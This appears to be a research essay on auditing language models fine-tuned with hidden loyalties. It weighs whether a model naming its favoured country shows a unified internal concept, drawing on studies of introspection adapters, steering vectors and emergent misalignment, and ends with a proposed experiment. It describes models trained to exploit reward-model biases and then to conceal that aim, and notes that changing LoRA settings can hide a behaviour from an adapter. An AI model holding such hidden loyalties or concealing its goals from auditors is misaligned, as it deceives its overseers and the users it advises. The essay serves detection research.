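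The vector's effect is modest, however. If the starting rate was below 10%, as in the comparison of model sizes, then 2.38 times that is less than 24%, so adding a constant vector would not explain most of the full adapter's success. The vector might also work by making the model more likely to admit to something, while leakage from the fine-tuning determines which word it gives.

In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues found a related effect that also favors elicitation. They trained models to explain the predictions of similar models, but the explanations often fit the trained model's own current behavior better than the other model's. This happened only while the two models stayed similar enough. Training on reports can evidently make a model draw on information about itself, even when the reports describe another model.

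The case for decoding starts from a simple identity. If δ is the change from fine-tuning, then

(M ⊕ δ) ⊕ A = (M ⊕ A) ⊕ δ

because adding two changes to the same weights gives the same result in either order. The left side describes a fine-tuned model with a reporting adapter. The right side describes a trained interpreter, M ⊕ A, that receives the weight change δ as its input. Goel and colleagues point out that both descriptions are correct, and they leave open whether their adapter works mainly on weights or on activations.

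The amount of training the adapter needed fits decoding better than it fits encouraging the models to say what they already knew, for which a few dozen examples might have been enough. With 4 training models, the adapter scored 1.19, no better than the unaided model. It scored 2.32 with 36 and 4.73 with 1,165. Its failure to transfer between topics and news stories also suggests that it learned a skill tied to one kind of weight change.

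To find where in the network the report comes from, Yoshida and colleagues took pairs of models, one that had become safer and one that had become riskier, and copied activations from one to the other. Copying activations from late layers changed the report most, and in those layers the output of the original weights had a larger effect than the adapters' output. The original weights therefore seem to produce much of the report, but from activations that the adapters have already altered in earlier layers. A simple classifier could often decode the same information from the model's activations about as accurately as the adapters reported it.

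The two views differ most over what it means when an adapter reports nothing. If adapters elicit what a model has learned, a negative result is some evidence that the model has no loyalty. If they decode weights, it may mean only that the suspect model's fine-tuning doesn't resemble anything in the adapter's training set. With the French-phrase model, changing the LoRA settings was enough to hide a behavior that the adapter had reported perfectly. Before trusting a negative result, an auditor should plant a known loyalty in several copies of the suspect model, using different training settings, and check that the adapter names it in each.

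## What a correct name shows about a single internal concept

Suppose the Norway model answers "Norway" when an auditor asks whom it favors, far more often than a model trained to favor Portugal does. The model may have a unified representation, a single internal concept of the party it serves that produces both the slanted advice and the answer, but it could also name Norway correctly without one. If it does have one, an auditor could watch for the concept while the model advises on fishing rights, or remove it and expect the loyalty to disappear on every topic.

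### Three explanations for the same answer

If the representation is unified, the model has something like a variable for "the party I serve", which training has set to Norway. The model uses that variable both when it advises on gas exports and when it answers the auditor.

The salience hypothesis is that Norway has only become more prominent in the model, or more positively represented. The model mentions Norway readily and describes it favorably, so it also names Norway when asked for a favorite. Under this hypothesis, the model does not represent Norway as the party whose interests its advice should advance.

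The separate-habits hypothesis is that the model learned one habit from conversations about fishing and another from conversations about gas. Under this hypothesis, the model answers "Norway" using a description of itself that it stores elsewhere and may have learned from documents, and the habits and the description agree only because the same people wrote the training data.

An auditor could try to tell these apart by removing a direction v from the model's activations, replacing each activation h with h − (h·v)v, where v has length 1. The auditor could also describe Norway without naming it, or ask about topics the training didn't cover.

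| Hypothesis | Remove the direction | Describe Norway without naming it | Change the topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unified representation | Favoring and naming both weaken | The model still favors Norway | The model favors Norway wherever it has a stake |
| Salience or liking | Both weaken, and so do stray mentions of Norway | Favoring appears only if the description brings Norway to mind | Norway comes up more often, but the advice may not help it |
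| Separate habits | One habit weakens, while the others and the answer remain | Depends on what each habit responds to | Favoring stops, but the answer stays the same |

Removing a direction can show that favoring Norway and naming it are separate habits, but it does not reliably distinguish a unified representation from salience, because in either case favoring and naming should weaken together. A better test is to make a request that involves Norway but would hurt it. If a user asks for help organizing a boycott of Norwegian salmon, a model that serves Norway should discourage the boycott, while a model for which Norway is only salient might help enthusiastically.

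The three can also mix. A model might use one representation for fishing, gas and shipping, and have a separate habit for public contracts.

### From the name to the concept

The argument from a correct name to a unified representation needs five premises:

1. Training the model to favor Norway caused the answer.
2. The answer comes from the disposition to favor Norway, and not from leakage or a remembered description.
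3. Whatever produces the answer also produces the slanted advice.
4. The same thing produces the slant on every topic.
5. That thing represents Norway as the party the model serves.

A large naming lift supports premise 1. Asking about a stranger's preferences and leaving any label such as "PRISM-4" out of the prompt both test premise 2. But passing all of these checks would show only that some disposition toward Norway affects the model's answer. The remaining premises are about what happens inside the model and need a different kind of evidence.

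### Whether the advice and the answer share a cause

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* provides the most direct test of premise 3. The team trained a model with 32 billion parameters to choose on behalf of invented characters with random preferences. The model learned the behavior well before it could report it. At an earlier checkpoint, its choices correlated 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its reports correlated only about 0.25 with its choices. At a later checkpoint in the same training run, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83.

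The team then used small extra adapters to teach each checkpoint new characters, one at a time. They kept 32 pairs of models in which both models chose well but only the one built on the later checkpoint reported accurately. By turning each extra adapter on gradually, they estimated how much each of its parts contributed to choosing and how much to reporting. The cosine similarity between these two sets of contributions averaged 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. The 95% interval for the difference is 0.16 to 0.36.

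The two groups also differed in which layer contributed most. In the accurate models, it was layer 38 of 64 for both tasks. In the inaccurate models, it was layer 38 for reporting but layer 49 for choosing, so the information about preferences may have come too late to affect the report. A further experiment supports this explanation. A 14-billion-parameter model couldn't report its preferences when the team trained all 40 of its layers, but it did markedly better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20.

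This is good evidence that accurate reports and behavior *can* share a cause, but it is less useful for interpreting a one-word answer. Each report in the experiment consisted of five numbers that had to match random preferences, which is very hard to do by luck or leakage, while "Norway" could be right for many reasons. With a similarity of 0.34, choosing and reporting could also involve much separate machinery, although they require different kinds of output, so we should not expect a value near 1.

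The strongest evidence against a shared cause comes from a study of risk-taking, *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used nine methods to build steering vectors for four open-weight models. They tested each vector on two gambling games and two personality questionnaires, and compared its effect with that of random vectors.

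Vectors made from descriptions of risk-loving people changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests but changed the gambling in none of 40. Vectors made from the model's own choices in a game changed the gambling in all 16 tests but had weak, inconsistent effects on the questionnaires. Only vectors made from direct instructions to take or avoid risk in the game changed both, and just 32% of their effect on gambling remained after the team removed surface cues such as a preference for larger quantities.

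The vectors that changed gambling were nearly at right angles to those that changed self-description. Removing one kind left 92% to 102% of the other's effect. The team could also add the two kinds together. When they reversed the sign of one, the model's stated and actual willingness to take risks moved in opposite directions in 69% to 89% of combinations. By analogy, someone might be able to make a model favor Norway but name Portugal when asked.

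These results seem to conflict with the earlier finding that a single vector, trained only on risky choices, makes a model both choose risk and say "risk". One way to reconcile them is to write the trained vector as a sum, v = b + r, where b affects the behavior and r affects the report. Such a vector would change both even if b and r were unrelated. But training on choices rewards only b, so it is unclear why r would appear unless the model's internal mechanisms link the two.

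The type of vector may explain more. Kocielnik and colleagues found that vectors made from the model's choices in one game kept only 7% of their effect in the other game, so those vectors probably captured something about flipping cards or pumping balloons rather than risk in general. A vector trained on many different scenarios has to capture what those scenarios have in common. The questions also differed, since a personality questionnaire has no questions about what a model learned in fine-tuning. None of the four models had been trained on risk, so the experiment shows how they represent risk by default, not how they would represent a learned disposition.

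Premise 3 therefore holds for some models and fails for others, and a correct name doesn't show which kind an auditor is dealing with.

### Different behaviors and different topics

If the Norway model had a separate habit for each topic, the directions behind its advice on fishing and on gas might have little in common. Bozoukov and colleagues ran the experiment that looks most like a test of this, comparing three kinds of vector from their risk-trained and insecure-code copies of one model. The cosine similarities ranged from −0.27 to 0.19, with most close to zero. When they removed the insecure-code directions from the risk vectors, the share of self-aware answers about risk stayed between 0.92 and 1.00.

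The removal adds less than it appears to, because removing one vector's component from another can have little effect when the two are already almost at right angles. If their cosine is c, the remaining vector has √(1 − c²) of the original length, which is 96% even when c is −0.27.

More importantly, taking risks and writing insecure code are different behaviors, so there is little reason to expect a model to use one concept for both. The result rules out a general "self-awareness" direction that works for any behavior, but it leaves open whether a single loyalty, such as loyalty to Norway, would split into separate parts for fishing and gas.

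### Why dissimilar vectors may mean the same thing

An auditor who trained the Norway model twice from different random starting points and extracted a vector each time might find the two vectors nearly at right angles. This has happened with a simpler latent, an arithmetic function. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* reports that steering vectors trained for the same function in five separate runs had low cosine similarity with each other, yet vectors trained this way let the model identify the function.

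Low similarity is compatible with a single concept. Suppose that later layers respond only to a component u, and that each run adds a different component, n₁ or n₂, which those layers ignore:

v₁ = u + n₁ and v₂ = u + n₂

If n₁ and n₂ are equally long and at right angles to each other and to u, the cosine similarity is

|u|² / (|u|² + |n|²)

When n is three times as long as u, this is only 0.1, even though the two vectors have exactly the same effect. The real vectors may differ for another reason, such as the model having several routes to the same answer. Either way, comparing angles is a weak test, and it is better to replace one vector with the other and see what happens.

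The same dissimilarity makes it hard to use a Norway direction found in one model to check others. It also complicates removal, because deleting v₁ would leave most of v₂ in place.

### Shared directions behind broad misalignment

Research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrow harmful data makes it harmful in general, comes closer to testing one disposition across several topics. Haseeb and Tahir (2026) note in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* that Soligo and colleagues found similar directions for misalignment in models trained separately on different harmful data. Kutsyk and Zieliński add that removing a direction taken from one of these models suppressed misalignment in the others.

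Haseeb and Tahir looked for shared components as well as shared directions. They trained three copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. In each copy, they ranked the attention heads, the separate units of the attention mechanism, by how far each pushed the original model toward misalignment. Three heads were among the top five in all three copies. Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the output of each copy's top five heads with the original model's output.

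| Training data | Misaligned answers | After restoring the top five heads | After restoring random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

They also moved the output of the three shared heads from one copy to another. The transplanted output recovered 59% to 119% of the effect that the receiving copy's own heads had on its preference for harmful answers. Comparing angles can't provide this kind of replacement test, although this one used only nine prompts.

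The shared structure may exist before any harmful training. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, had an ordinary 14-billion-parameter Qwen model read the same answers under two instructions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. The differences in activations between the two conditions overlapped heavily across four unrelated subjects and defined a small set of directions.

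When Nadaf removed those directions throughout training on harmful advice, the rate of broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing random directions instead left it at 27.5%. Adding Nadaf's directions to the original model, without any harmful training, raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about GPT-4o, in which a "toxic persona" feature controlled broad misalignment most strongly.

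A loyalty could work in much the same way. Nadaf describes an "inference" account, in which a model trained on bad advice infers what kind of author would write it and then writes like that author everywhere. Pretraining data includes plenty of diplomats, lobbyists and patriots, so training on advice that suits Norway might lead the model to write like someone who works for Norway. It would then have a unified representation that also covers topics absent from the fine-tuning data. In the rival "accumulation" account, training for one task changes directions that also affect other behavior, so the breadth is a by-product.

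### How far the analogy goes

Recklessness is a broad trait, and reckless people appear in pretraining text about almost any subject. Authors who secretly work for Norway are much rarer. The three sets of harmful advice were also similar in tone, so the heads they share might represent that tone as much as any disposition.

The basic phenomenon may also be less stable than these experiments suggest. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that small features of the training data had large effects. Differences in answer length largely explained why a few well-behaved examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once. The paper finds only limited evidence for stable internal signs of misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that measured rates can shift substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and that researchers still disagree about why narrow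 training has broad effects.

Transfer between topics is also uneven. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that, in synthetic tasks, misalignment taught in one domain spread further to others when the original model was better at the task. The suggested explanation is that a model uses shared computations for tasks it has learned well and more topic-specific ones for tasks it has not. If so, a loyalty might spread easily from one kind of bid comparison to another but not to an unfamiliar task such as drafting a fisheries treaty. An auditor who found no favoring in the treaty could wrongly conclude that the model had only separate habits.

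Even if a model's behavior and self-reports reflect the same disposition, they may not have the same cause. Vaugrante and colleagues argue that they do in their models, because self-ratings rose and fell with harmful behavior, which the researchers take as a sign of internal representations that track the behavior. But training could have changed two separate mechanisms at once. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) describes six datasets used to make a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model misaligned. Some of the resulting models behaved harmfully, rated themselves as misaligned and, when shown two AI systems, identified with the misaligned one. Whether reports matched behavior depended on the dataset, which is hard to explain if every report comes from one shared direction.

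### What removing a direction can establish

Nadaf's results also show how easily a removal test could mislead an auditor. Removing the directions during training completely prevented broad misalignment, but removing them from a model that had already learned the harmful behavior reduced it by only 36%, with a 95% interval from 17% to 52%. An auditor who ran only the second test might conclude that most of the behavior did not depend on those directions, even though it failed to form when they were removed during training.

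Editing the weights did no better. After Nadaf removed the directions from some of the model's weight matrices, a dose of the same size still restored the behavior, even though about 97% of the direction that carried it lay in the space he had removed. So if a Norway model keeps its loyalty after an edit, the edit may have failed to remove what produces that loyalty.

Successful removal is also hard to interpret. Removal during training also eliminated the narrow habit of giving bad advice, which the model otherwise showed at a rate of about 0.90. The narrow and broad habits may be the same thing, as a unified representation would predict, or the model may have lost the ability to write as any kind of bad adviser. Nadaf did not test that ability in this model, and all his results come from a single model. The equivalent mistake with the Norway model would be to remove its knowledge of Norway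 and report that its loyalty had been removed. To avoid this, the auditor should check that the edited model can still name Norway's capital and write a speech for its trade minister.

### Whether the name stands for a beneficiary

A model could use a single representation of Norway in all its advice and still not serve Norway. This is premise 5, and the best evidence about it comes from the model that Lamerton and Roger trained without any examples of refusal. They tested it on several kinds of new conversations.

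| Type of conversation | Number | Loyal behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme plan that would help the politician | 200 | 77% |
| Extreme plan directed against the politician | 100 | 39% |
| Extreme plan involving a different politician | 100 | 19% |
| No extreme views | 100 | 5% |

The salience hypothesis would predict the 39% rate. Lamerton and Roger conclude that the model had learned to respond to extreme content *about* the politician, not just to content that would help the politician. The rate alone doesn't show whether the model encouraged the politician's opponents or tried to win them over, and only encouraging them would be clearly disloyal. Still, a loyal agent would have little reason to encourage extreme acts in most of these conversations.

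The 19% reflects a different kind of imprecision. It corresponds to a principal selectivity of 81%, compared with 99% to 100% for the three models whose training included refusals. The spillover mostly involved politicians who resembled the intended one. One of them set off the behavior in 9 of 17 conversations, and another in none of 11. These samples are small, and manual checks of the judge suggest the overall rate was closer to 13% than 19%. But the pattern suggests the model learned to favor a *type* of politician.

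If such a model named the intended politician, the answer would be correct but too specific. The politician might just be the best-known example of the type. For the Norway model, a control trained to favor Sweden would help detect this problem.

The models trained with refusals were far more selective. Each showed the behavior at most five times in the 200 conversations that were about the right politician but lacked the condition, including the 100 extreme plans against that politician. Salience alone can't explain this, because the politician's name was just as prominent in those conversations. But these models were trained to refuse in similar cases, so they may have learned a set of exceptions instead of a concept of whom to help. A fairer test would use a way of helping or hurting the politician that resembles nothing in the training data.

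These more precise models still didn't fully reveal their loyalty when direct questions left out the entity's name. More precise behavior evidently doesn't make a model's report accurate.

### When a model doesn't give the name

The reverse argument also fails, because a model can have a unified goal and never state it. The clearest example is a model that exploits the supposed biases of the reward models that grade answers during training. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on invented documents describing 52 such biases, including one toward answers that recommend films and another toward numbers with unnecessary decimal places. They then rewarded the model for exploiting most of these biases, held five back, and finally trained it to conceal what it was doing.

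The model also came to exploit the five held-back biases more, although it was never rewarded for doing so. We would expect this if the model had a general aim of pleasing reward models and had learned about those five biases from the documents, but not if it had only learned separate habits.

The team also used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many separate features, and found one feature that may be a trace of the common aim. It was active when the model recommended films, quoted the populations of countries, added needless decimals or urged users to vote, and also on the invented documents. This is weaker evidence than the behavior, because the feature also responds to chemistry and technology in the original Llama, and the team did not report testing whether switching it off would stop the habits.

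Before the concealment training, an automated questioner could get the model to explain that its odd habits came from biases in reward models. Afterward, the model almost never confessed this, but it exploited the biases about as often as before. The model may have relied on the documents for its earlier explanations, but its later silence can't mean that it lacked the aim, since its behavior hadn't changed.

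Shenoy and colleagues then questioned this model with their introspection adapter attached. Across 100 general questions, the model reported 16 of the 52 behaviors, compared with two without the adapter. One of the 16 was a bias it had never been rewarded for exploiting. But it never stated that it was trying to score well with reward models.

The result doesn't show that the goal was missing. Each model in the adapter's training set was paired with a description of a single behavior, so the adapter was not trained to find what several behaviors have in common. With the adapter, the Norway model might likewise report separate habits, such as "I recommend Norwegian salmon" and "I play down the risks of Arctic drilling", without mentioning a loyalty. An auditor should therefore collect all the reported habits and ask who would benefit from them together. This would find the beneficiary even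 if the model's habits are really separate, but it would not show that the model has any concept of a beneficiary.

A model can also fail to report a goal because it uses the goal too late in its computation, as with the models whose choices depended most on layer 49. This can happen even if no one trained the model to hide the goal.

### A proposed experiment

This is a proposal, and its numbers are suggestions. It would use one open-weight model with about 32 billion parameters, because only the largest Qwen3 model in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* began to report its newly learned preferences accurately.

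The experiment would fine-tune copies of a model to each favor one of ten countries, including Norway, Portugal and Sweden, with three random starting points per country. The training conversations would cover fishing, gas, shipping and public contracts, but not research funding or tourism, which would be reserved for later tests. The replies would favor the country without naming it, and no training document would describe the preference.

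Two more sets of models would show what the alternatives look like. The salience models would train on text that mentions Norway constantly, with equal amounts of praise and criticism. The separate-habits models would favor Norway on fishing, Portugal on gas and other countries on the remaining topics. They would also train on documents stating that the models favor Norway.

Behavioral tests should measure naming lift with open questions, including questions about a stranger. They should also measure favoring on the two new topics and in bids that identify the country only by description. The most informative cases would pair a policy that mentions Norway in every paragraph but mainly benefits Denmark with one that never mentions Norway but clearly helps it. A model that favors Norway's interests should prefer the second policy, while a model for which Norway is only salient should lean toward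 the first. With 400 different questions of each type, the 95% interval for a rate would extend at most about 5 percentage points either way.

**Swapping the country.** Run the Norway and Portugal models on the same fishing questions, with no country named, and average their activations at one layer. Call the averages m_N and m_P. Then change the Norway model's activations at that layer to

h′ = h + (m_P − m_N)

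and ask it about fishing, about gas and about whom it favors. For gas advice and for the report, calculate

T = (shift toward Portugal, in log-odds) / (shift toward Portugal on fishing questions, in log-odds)

If one representation drives everything, T should be well above zero for both, and should be similar across random starting points even when the vectors look different. If the model learned each behavior separately, the fishing advice should change while T stays near zero. Salience would also produce a high T, but then the answer about the stranger should shift toward Portugal just as much, and the model should do badly when the name and the interest conflict. Testing a random vector of the same length would show how much of any shift comes from disturbing the model.

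The swap should be repeated at several layers, because a model may use the country at an earlier layer for its report than for its advice. If the fishing advice doesn't change, the swap has failed and T can't be interpreted.

One test is to take the direction m_P − m_N from the finished models and train a new Norway model with that direction removed from its activations throughout. The training would use only gas conversations, since the direction came from fishing conversations. If the new model learns neither to favor Norway nor to name it, but still knows as much about the country as before, the same representation was probably necessary for both. If it learns to favor Norway but can't name it, the direction mattered only for naming it.
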